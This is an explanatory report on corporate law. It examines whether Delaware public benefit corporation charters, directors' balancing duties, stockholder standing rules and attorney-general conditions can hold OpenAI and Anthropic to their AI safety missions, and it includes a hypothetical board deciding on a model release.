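# Public benefit corporation charters and attorney-general conditions as ways to enforce AI safety missions

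## What separates a safety promise from a legal duty?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose founding charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs, and each has a mission in its charter about the safe or beneficial development of AI. In October 2025, OpenAI also accepted conditions on safety and governance from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who in turn did not oppose the company's restructuring.

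A public benefit corporation charter or an attorney general's conditions might make an AI company answerable in court for its safety mission. Most of AI companies' safety promises have no such legal backing.

### Promises that a company can withdraw

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, says the company's main reason was that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. The commentary also notes that a footnote in the earlier policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards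 if competitors did not match them, so the pause had always been conditional, although many readers took it as binding.

Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasoning and note that the company kept its existing safeguards. They worry that releasing a model without adequate protection would now do less damage to the company's reputation than it would have under the public pledge to pause. Reputation was the main thing holding the company to that pledge. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a "voluntary framework" when it announced the change, and by July the policy had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company keeps a separate compliance framework for its obligations under statutes, because it cannot rewrite those obligations on its own.

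A third-party review found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols (Delaware Public Media, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, agreeing to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Hiscott and Hendrycks (*AISN #83*, 2026) describe these commitments as voluntary. President Trump called them "morally binding", but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

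A published promise can still have some legal effect, because a company that misdescribes its practices may face a claim for deceiving customers or investors. But such a claim is about whether the description was accurate, and a company can usually avoid it by changing the policy openly, as Anthropic did.

### Five questions to ask of a commitment

A commitment becomes a legal duty when someone outside the company's management can enforce it. The duty's practical value depends on five questions.

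1. Where does the duty come from? A company can edit a policy on its website in an afternoon. To change its founding document it generally needs a vote of its board and its shareholders, and only a legislature can amend a statute. An agreement with a state official falls somewhere in between, depending on its terms.
2. Who owes it? The duty may fall on the company, on its directors, or on the directors of a nonprofit that controls the company. A nonprofit director's duty to a safety mission does little good if the nonprofit has no power over the business.
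3. Who can enforce it? Lawyers call the right to bring a particular claim standing. An unsafe AI system could harm a great many people who have no standing to enforce the developer's mission.
4. What can a court order? Money paid after the event is a poor remedy for a dangerous release. An order to halt the release, or to remove the directors who approved it, would matter more.
5. Does the law protect an employee who reports a breach? Outsiders rarely see safety tests or board papers, so a shareholder or an attorney general may learn of a breach only from someone inside. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids an employer to punish the employee who made it.

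### Corporations, charities and the attorney general

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, so it can hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Its founders create it by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state. The certificate states the corporation's purpose and binds its directors. Lawyers often call this certificate a charter, but the "OpenAI Charter" is a statement of principles that OpenAI publishes, not a certificate of incorporation.

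Shareholders elect a board of directors, which manages the business or oversees the executives who do. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty to those they serve. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide from Delaware Corporate Law, explains that care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders instead of for themselves. Loyalty begins with ensuring that the corporation acts consistently with its certificate, so a mission written there has more legal weight than one on a website. Delaware courts still give directors wide discretion. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly.

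A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn money but must spend it on its purpose, and its directors owe their loyalty to that purpose. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A charity's beneficiaries are often the public at large, but ordinary members of the public generally cannot sue over its conduct. Instead, the attorney general is responsible for enforcing the charity's duties. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general has a similar responsibility for charitable assets held in that state.

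A PBC is a business with stockholders who expect a return. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate. The directors do not owe this balancing duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it. So even if a charity and a PBC have identically worded safety missions in their founding documents, different people can enforce them.

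### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI has used most of these forms. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded it in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. They feared that a commercial company, particularly Google, would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave about $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024).

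By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. They put the cost of building AGI at around $10 billion and created a for-profit subsidiary to raise it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. The nonprofit kept full management control of the subsidiary, and investors accepted a cap on their profits, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The subsidiary's operating agreement, its governing contract, ranked the mission above any obligation to make a profit. This arrangement was legally strong because the attorneys general supervised the nonprofit's directors, those directors ran the business, and the mission came first in both the nonprofit and the subsidiary. OpenAI's critics would add that none of this prevented a string of scandals, and no attorney general had tested the arrangement in court.

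On 27 December 2024 OpenAI's board published a plan to end nonprofit control. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors providing the sums it needed wanted conventional shares, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October, after early news of the idea.

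Some of the opposition came from competitors. Musk, who had left OpenAI and founded the rival developer xAI, sued in August 2024, and Meta asked California's attorney general to block the conversion, according to The News International's *OpenAI announces restructuring plan to create public benefit corporation, raise capital*. In March 2025, a federal judge denied Musk's request for an order blocking the plan but offered to expedite a trial.

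The most developed legal case against the restructuring came in an April 2025 open letter from a coalition of legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees (Not For Private Gain, 2025). The letter urged Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan. Fortune counted more than 30 experts behind it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories argued that control of a leading AI developer served the nonprofit's purpose better than any sum of money could. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They also argued that the attorneys general could enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the public, but that once a PBC ran the business, only its shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and mission, and shareholders have financial reasons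 to favor profit.

OpenAI's main answer was that its structure put it at a disadvantage against rivals that could offer investors and employees ordinary shares. The coalition replied that the founders had deliberately accepted this disadvantage. OpenAI's early statements seem to support the coalition's view, but it remains unclear whether a nonprofit that fell far behind its competitors could still have done much for the mission.

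On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) changed its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control. The subsidiary would still become a PBC, and the profit caps would still be removed. The company said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. A week later, in a second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) objected that "control" could mean very little. A controlling shareholder can ordinarily elect directors, and sometimes remove them, but it does not run the company. Even directors chosen by the nonprofit would owe the ordinary balancing duty. The attorneys general supervise only the nonprofit, so they would lose oversight of any power it gave up. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject the revised plan, arguing that OpenAI had in practice operated as a for-profit since at least November 2023. In a letter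 to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) dismissed the positions of another group of petitioners as lacking "both factual and legal grounding" and as echoing those of its competitors.

Bonta's office reached a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025 (the California agreement). On 28 October, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement), and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The two documents contain the 2025 conditions, which deal mainly with nonprofit control and the mission's priority in safety decisions.

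According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation held 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation controls the company through special rights to appoint and replace the PBC's directors, because its stake is too small for control by ordinary voting.

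Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares this outcome with what came before. The table is based on that comparison, and the figures for the nonprofit's earlier stakes come from press reports.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; can halt a release on safety grounds |
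| Rank of the mission | Above profit | Balanced against profit | Above profit on safety and security; otherwise balanced |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |

The coalition judged that the result went against OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially improved on the 2024 plan. The journalist who writes Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, likewise saw a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on the profit caps. For enforcement, the important change from the 2024 plan is that a charity still has some power over the business, so the attorneys general still have directors to supervise.

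Other developers became PBCs without starting as charities. Altman named two of them, Anthropic and xAI, in May 2025 when he defended the revised plan and called the PBC the standard form for AGI developers, though xAI did not keep the status. If a developer did not start as a charity, any legal force its safety mission has must come from corporate law, and so depends on its directors' duties and its shareholders' willingness to sue.

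## What must the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation do for its mission?

The Delaware General Assembly created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 by adding a subchapter to the General Corporation Law, the statute that governs the state's business corporations. The ordinary rules still apply to a PBC except where the subchapter changes them. Section 362 defines the form and requires a stated public benefit, section 365 sets the directors' duties, and section 366 requires a periodic report to stockholders.

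These sections have changed little since. The history notes in the official Delaware Code list a 2015 amendment to section 362, a 2020 amendment to section 365 and none to section 366. They list no amendments from 2025 or 2026, but Delaware did rewrite other parts of its corporate law in 2025, including the rules on directors' conflicts of interest and stockholders' access to company records. Those rules apply to PBCs too.

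### Naming the benefit

A PBC's certificate of incorporation must identify at least one specific public benefit to promote. Section 362 defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on any category of people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such. It covers many kinds of effect, such as scientific, technological, artistic and religious ones, and sets no minimum size. An AI developer could name the advancement of science as its benefit and have no safety mission. What the directors must do therefore depends heavily on what the founders wrote in the certificate.

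Anthropic's 2021 certificate, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, committed the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions commit the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", with the aim of "the long term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), quotes the same wording from the certificate as amended in September 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public that November, describes the purpose in nearly identical terms.

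OpenAI Group PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit that controls it, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the two missions to be identical. OpenAI's December 2024 plan contained no such commitment, as Not For Private Gain points out, so the PBC might have ended up with a different public benefit.

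Anthropic's clause describes an activity, developing and maintaining AI responsibly. A stockholder who alleged a breach could point to the company's own conduct, such as skipping safety tests its engineers considered essential, even if no harm had followed. OpenAI's clause describes a result in the world, whoever builds the technology. A complaint could therefore extend beyond safety to who benefits, for example if the company reserved AGI for a handful of customers. But a stockholder complaining about one unsafe release would have to connect it to a distant result, and the directors could answer that the model was not AGI. The word "ensure" in the clause also sounds more demanding than section 362, which refers only to benefits "to be promoted".

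The wording also matters if a board considers stopping AI development. Anthropic's clause assumes that the company builds advanced AI, so directors who ended development on safety grounds would have to rely on the words "responsibly" and "long term". OpenAI's mission is easier to reconcile with not building it. In its Charter, OpenAI even promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. But the PBC's certificate doesn't include that promise, and Not For Private Gain concludes that it would have to in order to bind the company legally.

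Neither clause contains the word "safe". OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing it made in late 2025 omitted both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. However, a tax form does not bind directors as a certificate does, and Delaware's attorney general still reads safety into the mission, which her announcement on Delaware News (2025) describes as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. A court could well agree, since AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit humanity.

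A more concrete clause would still be much easier to enforce. If a certificate barred the company from releasing a model before an outside laboratory had tested it, a judge would only need to check whether the test took place. Under the existing clauses, a judge would have to decide what counts as responsible or as a benefit to humanity, and both terms are broad enough to include commercial success. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that a 2025 policy submission by OpenAI treats making useful AI tools as the main way to advance its mission. Directors who sincerely hold such views can describe almost any profitable release as serving the mission.

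### Balancing three interests

Section 365(a) requires the board to weigh the mission alongside the interests of stockholders and of people whom the company materially affects. It does not rank these three interests, assign them weights or guarantee the mission a minimum share of the board's attention or the company's money. The mission comes first only if the certificate puts it first, as Not For Private Gain stressed. OpenAI's certificate now does so for safety and security decisions, in what is known as the mission-only clause.

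Under section 365(b), a director's balancing decision satisfies the duty if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last requirement is very easy to meet. Even if a judge thinks the board struck the wrong balance and that most sensible people would agree, the decision meets this requirement if some person of sound judgment could have approved it. The test is close to the business judgment rule that protects directors of ordinary corporations.

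Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to the public beneficiaries or to people harmed by the company's conduct. If criminals used a carelessly released model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might sue the company for negligence, as it might sue any other business, but it could not sue the directors for neglecting the company's mission.

Directors also face little personal financial risk. Delaware lets a corporation's certificate excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. It also lets the corporation cover the legal costs of directors who acted in good faith. Under Section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who breaches the balancing duty has not been disloyal or acted in bad faith for the purposes of either rule, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Such a director would pay no damages if the company's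 certificate excuses careless decisions, as most large companies' certificates do.

Before 2020 a PBC had this protection only if its certificate included it, but now the protection applies unless the certificate excludes it. The wording might be broad enough to cover even a deliberate refusal to weigh the mission, which a Delaware court would normally treat as bad faith. But the protection concerns damages and legal costs, so a court could still find a breach and consider other remedies.

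### A release against a safety warning

Suppose a PBC with Anthropic's purpose clause has a new model ready. Its safety team reports in writing that testers got the model to plan a workable attack on hospital networks, and recommends eight more weeks of work. Waiting would cost about $400 million in sales. The seven directors spend an afternoon reading the report, questioning the head of the safety team and an outside expert, and discussing whether to restrict the model to vetted customers. They then vote to release it immediately, but only to vetted customers and with extra monitoring. The minutes list revenue as the main reason.

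A stockholder with enough shares to sue claims that the board failed to balance. A court would probably reason as follows.

1. The decision involves all three interests. Stockholders want the sales, an attack would materially affect hospitals and their patients, and the certificate names responsible development as the public benefit.
2. The directors informed themselves. The written warning actually helps them on this point, because the minutes show that they read it and questioned the person responsible for it.
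3. The directors had no disqualifying interest. They own shares that may rise after the release, but under section 365(c) share ownership alone does not create a conflict in a balancing decision, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation.
4. A person of sound judgment could have approved the release. The restrictions lowered the risk, the size of the remaining risk was uncertain, and the revenue could pay for further safety research.

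A court would uphold the decision even though revenue was the main reason for it. The directors do not have to prove that the mission benefited on balance, or that the eight weeks of work would have achieved little.

The same test would protect the directors if they had waited and given up the $400 million. Directors of an ordinary corporation can usually defend a delay too, by arguing that a disaster would hurt the company in the long run. PBC directors can openly accept a loss to stockholders for the sake of hospitals and patients.

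Now suppose the chief executive asks for approval by email that evening and the directors agree without opening the report. They did not inform themselves, so they lose the protection of section 365(b). Delaware courts would consider whether the directors were grossly negligent. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a board was grossly negligent when it approved the sale of its company after a two-hour meeting without having studied the terms. The stockholder in the example would have a good claim that the directors breached their duty, but probably could not recover damages, because certificates of incorporation usually excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness.

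The result is harder to predict if the directors study the sales forecasts for a whole day but refuse to hear the safety team. The stockholder would argue that directors cannot balance interests they have refused to learn about. The directors would reply that they made an informed business decision that a sensible person could approve. The stockholder's argument looks stronger, because the directors must balance three interests and informed themselves about only one, but the statute does not settle the point.

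A personal interest would change the case more. If four of the seven directors secretly owned shares in a customer that would profit greatly from the model's release this quarter, those four could not claim to be disinterested. They would also lose the default protection from damages, which applies only when there is no conflict, and a court would examine the release much more closely. A large cash bonus tied to the launch date could have the same effect. Section 365(b) applies to each director separately, so a colleague who had no such interest and decided carefully could still rely on it.

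A challenge to the decision as irrational would succeed only if the facts were extreme. For example, the report might contain strong evidence that the release will probably kill many people, when a fix would take two days and the delay would cost almost nothing. No sensible person would approve the release in that case. But real warnings about AI models usually concern risks of uncertain size, and a board can nearly always point to competitors with similar models or to users who would benefit.

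If the release also broke a safety statute and the directors knew it, they could not defend the release as a reasonable balance, because Delaware law does not allow directors to knowingly break the law for profit. A clear statutory ban would help the stockholder more than most changes to the purpose clause. If the directors had never set up any way for safety warnings to reach them, a separate issue would be whether they had breached their duty of oversight. At OpenAI, the mission-only clause would prevent the directors from considering the $400 million at all.

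### Reporting to stockholders

At least once every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it materially affects. Under section 366, the statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, objective facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outside body certify it unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

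A board can therefore judge the company by standards the board itself set. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report on the share sale, cites experts who say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, adds that people immersed in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe their work benefits humanity and never ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit.

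Anthropic does more than section 366 requires. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is public, and the company plans to issue one every year. On its website Anthropic lists the five goals, or "pillars", against which it assesses itself:

- Developers can build and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm.
- Developers everywhere follow safe practices, backed by regulation.
- Democracies hold the lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace.
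- AI brings unprecedented economic growth and prosperity.
- People everywhere share in the benefits.

Only the first two are mainly about safety, and the others could count in favor of an early release. A board that wants democracies to stay ahead, or growth to come sooner, has a mission-based reason to move fast. In the report's foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, acknowledges that the company directly controls only some of the outcomes. Her examples of progress include a World Health Organization office that now produces its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day, and more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found with Claude, the company's AI model. These are benefits of the product, but they would not help a stockholder learn whether the board had ever overruled a safety warning.

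The 2025 conditions require OpenAI to publish a report on its mission every year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to state in its first report how much money and how many staff support safety oversight, because general descriptions would not let outsiders track changes over time.

Even a statement written only for stockholders can be useful evidence. If the board adopts a measurable safety standard and the company falls short of it, the statement must include the facts about the shortfall. Missing the target would not in itself breach the balancing duty, but it would give a stockholder something specific to ask about, and a misleading statement could lead to a claim that the company deceived investors. A board can reduce both risks by choosing vague standards.

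### Permission or constraint?

One main view is that the PBC form mostly permits directors to pursue a mission if they want to. The other is that it constrains them, though more through disclosure, norms and investors' choices than through lawsuits.

The companies' own descriptions include both permissive and mandatory language. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that Delaware law "expressly permits" its directors to balance the three interests, which gives the board "legal latitude". In its S-1, Anthropic writes "we are required to balance" them. OpenAI describes its PBC as "required to advance its stated mission". The word "shall" in section 365 supports the mandatory language. But under the test in section 365(b), a court will accept nearly any careful and honest balance, so directors have a great deal of freedom in practice.

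That freedom can be valuable. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, pointed Ortutay to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. In Gadinis's view, even if Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on the public against the price. An AI company's board might face a similar choice if a less careful developer tried to buy it. PBC status also makes it easier to defend gifts such as Anthropic's pledge of at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

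However, a permission has little effect if directors do not want to use it. Anthropic was already a PBC when it dropped its promise to pause development, and a board could easily present its worry about less responsible rivals as a judgment about humanity's long-term benefit. Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, for instance if competition from Chinese models tempts American companies to loosen their safeguards.

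Those who think PBC status constrains directors can point to pressures outside court. A PBC's stock certificates must state its status conspicuously, and the cover page of Anthropic's S-1 describes the duty to balance. Investors therefore have fair warning that the board may give up some profit, and those who dislike this can invest elsewhere. Gadinis thinks the pressure on a listed company to be transparent could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure, because many more people will ask questions and the company will want investors' trust. A public mission may also influence whom a company hires and what its staff will tolerate.

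These pressures can also work against the mission. Investors may ask far more questions about revenue than about safety, and a fall in the share price is easier to see than a small increase in the risk of catastrophe. Gadinis (2026) argued in a Fortune article, *Berkeley Law professor*, that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

Because the law leaves so much to the directors' judgment, it matters a great deal who chooses them. Anthropic has given part of the power to choose them to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the listed company's seven directors. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders control that election with 50.1% of the votes. The trust helps nominate the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that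 the founders will probably control. The trust has a board majority only if the seventh director counts as one of its own. Gadinis notes that the trustees cannot make the company's everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors if they disagree with them.

There is little evidence on whether PBC status changes what AI companies do. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a qualitative study for the AI Now Institute, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is a conventional corporation. Lévesque concludes that all three favor money when it conflicts with their missions, and attributes this largely to the cost of building AI. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

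If a conventional corporation and two PBCs behave alike, their legal form probably matters less than the market they share. But three companies are a very small sample, and comparing them cannot show how OpenAI or Anthropic would have behaved as ordinary corporations. Other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, are also a poor guide because they are far smaller and neglecting their missions would do much less harm. Decisions in which safety and revenue clearly conflicted would be the most informative, but AI companies make most of them in private.

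## Which shareholders can sue over a neglected mission, and what can they win?

Only stockholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit against the mission. Under section 367 of the current Delaware Code, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold is lower for any company worth more than $100 million, so it applies to a large listed AI developer.

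Stockholders can pool their shares to reach the threshold, so a hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could sue a listed company together. They must meet the threshold on the day they file, but section 367 does not require their holding to stay above it if the share price later falls.

The older text, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only derivative suits, which a stockholder brings on the corporation's behalf. A small stockholder could argue that the threshold did not apply to a suit in their own name. Delaware's legislature ended that argument in 2020 by extending the threshold to any action to enforce the balancing duty. The code's history notes list no change to section 367 since then.

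Customers and members of the public cannot sue over a neglected mission because the directors owe them no duty under section 365(b), but they can sue as stockholders if they buy enough stock. Employees have no special right to sue either. Shares they own count toward the required stake, but options and unvested stock awards probably don't, because these are only rights to receive shares later.

Section 367 leaves the ordinary conditions for derivative suits in place. Under section 327, the plaintiff must have owned stock when the board made the decision. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares when the company listed in November 2026 could not bring a derivative suit over its February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause. But section 327 sets no minimum holding, so someone who owned a few shares in February could apparently buy more before filing to reach section 367's minimum.

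A derivative claim belongs to the corporation, so its board normally decides whether to pursue it. To take that decision away from the board, a stockholder must show that at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially, often because they would probably be personally liable. Section 365(c) makes this hard to show, because it shields directors who have no conflict of interest from most personal liability. A court might therefore let the accused directors decide whether the case proceeds. A stockholder who sues in their own name avoids this problem but must show a direct injury, rather than one suffered through the company. No Delaware court seems to have decided whether neglecting the mission injures stockholders directly or only through the company.

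### The threshold at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is not listed, so its stockholders need to hold 2% of its shares to sue. Based on the value of the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in October 2025, the whole company was worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 2% stake would be worth $20 billion.

The Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than 2%. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that led OpenAI's large funding round in 2025, probably does too. A thousand employees who each held $10 million of stock could together just reach the threshold at the October 2025 value. Of these shareholders, the Foundation has the clearest interest in the mission, but it can replace the PBC's directors without going to court.

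OpenAI's mission-only clause may offer smaller holders a way around the threshold. Section 367 applies to suits that enforce the balancing duty, and the clause forbids balancing on safety and security issues. A stockholder could argue that a suit over a breach of the clause instead enforces the certificate of incorporation and so requires no minimum holding. OpenAI would reply that the clause only adjusts the balancing duty. No court has ruled on this.

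Anthropic's stockholders were in a similar position to OpenAI's until 19 November 2026, when the company listed on Nasdaq at $83 a share. The stock closed that day at about $97, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. A 2% stake was then worth $35 billion, but a stockholder needed only $2 million of stock, about 1/875,000 of the company, to sue.

The number of shares worth $2 million depends on the share price. The table uses the November prices in AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) and the December price in TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, a Chinese market bulletin.

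| Date | Price | Shares needed to sue |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November (offer price) | $83.00 | 24,097 |
| Week of 23 November (low) | $73.85 | 27,082 |
| 30 November (close) | $106.45 | 18,789 |
| 4 December (9:47 a.m.) | $114.44 | 17,477 |

An investor with 18,000 shares could not have sued at the closing price on 30 November but could have on the morning of 4 December. At the December price, 2% of the company would be worth about $41 billion. If OpenAI lists its shares, the threshold for suing its directors will also drop to $2 million.

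Section 367's threshold depends on the number or value of a plaintiff's shares, not their votes, so the Class N shares held by Amazon and Google should count toward it. Class N shares have almost no voting rights but the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes all five classes of Anthropic stock in detail. Amazon may own up to 12% of the company, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

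The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, holds a single Class T share with no economic rights. Anthropic created the trust to help protect the mission, but that share alone almost certainly would not let it sue over the balancing duty. Employees receive Class E shares, which also have no economic rights and so probably add nothing to the value of an employee's holding.

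Public investors have little influence through voting. A single Class F share gives the founders a majority of the votes, and Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The listing did, however, give public investors an affordable way to sue.

### The first decision on a PBC's directors

Delaware's courts have said very little about PBCs. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a July 2026 ruling as the first on PBCs by the Court of Chancery, the state's main court for corporate disputes. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the ruling more narrowly, as the court's first on the balancing test in a change of control. Under either description, no stockholder appears to have won a Delaware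 judgment that a PBC's directors neglected its mission.

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed a suit over a financing deal, brought by stockholders of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025, MPower urgently needed cash to meet the terms of its loans. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of the stock, offered financing that would let them convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares and end up with almost 85% of the company.

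A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, sought other offers and approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had asked for a stockholder vote, but MPower never held one. Investors with nearly 30% of the stock then sued, arguing that the directors should have searched harder for a better deal. Their stake was well above the 2% that section 367 requires, and Cook did not discuss the section.

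Cook held that the plaintiffs had to allege facts showing that the directors failed the lenient test in section 365(b). The complaint covered only the search for a better deal, which concerns one of the three interests that a PBC's directors must balance. In a later brief, the plaintiffs argued that the directors had not balanced the interests at all, because nothing in the record showed that they had. Cook rejected this argument as too late and unsupported by specific facts. A stockholder in an AI company would likewise need evidence of what the directors did or ignored, and could not rely on a gap in the public record.

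The opinion somewhat helps a stockholder whose board studied the sales forecasts but refused to hear the safety team. Cook treated being "informed" as covering all three interests, so the stockholder could allege the kind of failure that the MPower investors never did. But he did not say whether ignorance of one interest would be enough, or whether the directors must have neglected all three.

He was less helpful on the rule against decisions that no person of sound judgment would approve. He compared it to the rule against corporate waste, which in Delaware means that a company got literally nothing for what it gave up, and MPower had received the cash it needed. Taken literally, this comparison would protect almost any release of an AI model, however dangerous, because the company would earn something from it. A court might well adapt the test if many lives were at stake, since waste is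 a rule about bad bargains.

Cook thought a stockholder might conceivably show bad faith if directors had "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests. But section 365(c), he said, would still seem to protect directors who had no conflict of interest from damages. The lenders also escaped liability, because they could not have assisted a breach that the plaintiffs had failed to establish. An investor that pressed an AI company to release a model early could use the same defense.

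The ruling also gives PBC directors more freedom to protect a mission. *Revlon* (1986) requires the board of an ordinary corporation to seek the best price for stockholders when it sells control. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, though a court might still review a sale more closely than an ordinary business decision. This supports Gadinis's point about Twitter, and it gives an AI company's board a recent decision to cite if it turns down a high bid from a careless developer.

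### Inspecting the company's records

Cook noted that the MPower investors could have demanded company records before suing but did not. Section 220 of the General Corporation Law gives every stockholder this right, however few shares they own. The stockholder must state a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and describe the purpose and the records sought with reasonable precision. A stockholder investigating wrongdoing also needs a credible basis for suspecting it, which a press report or an employee's complaint might provide.

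Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. A stockholder can now generally obtain a fixed set of formal documents, including the certificate of incorporation, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to directors for their decisions, and questionnaires on directors' independence. Before the change, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails if the formal records were inadequate. A stockholder who wants more must now show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the extra records are essential. However, if a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

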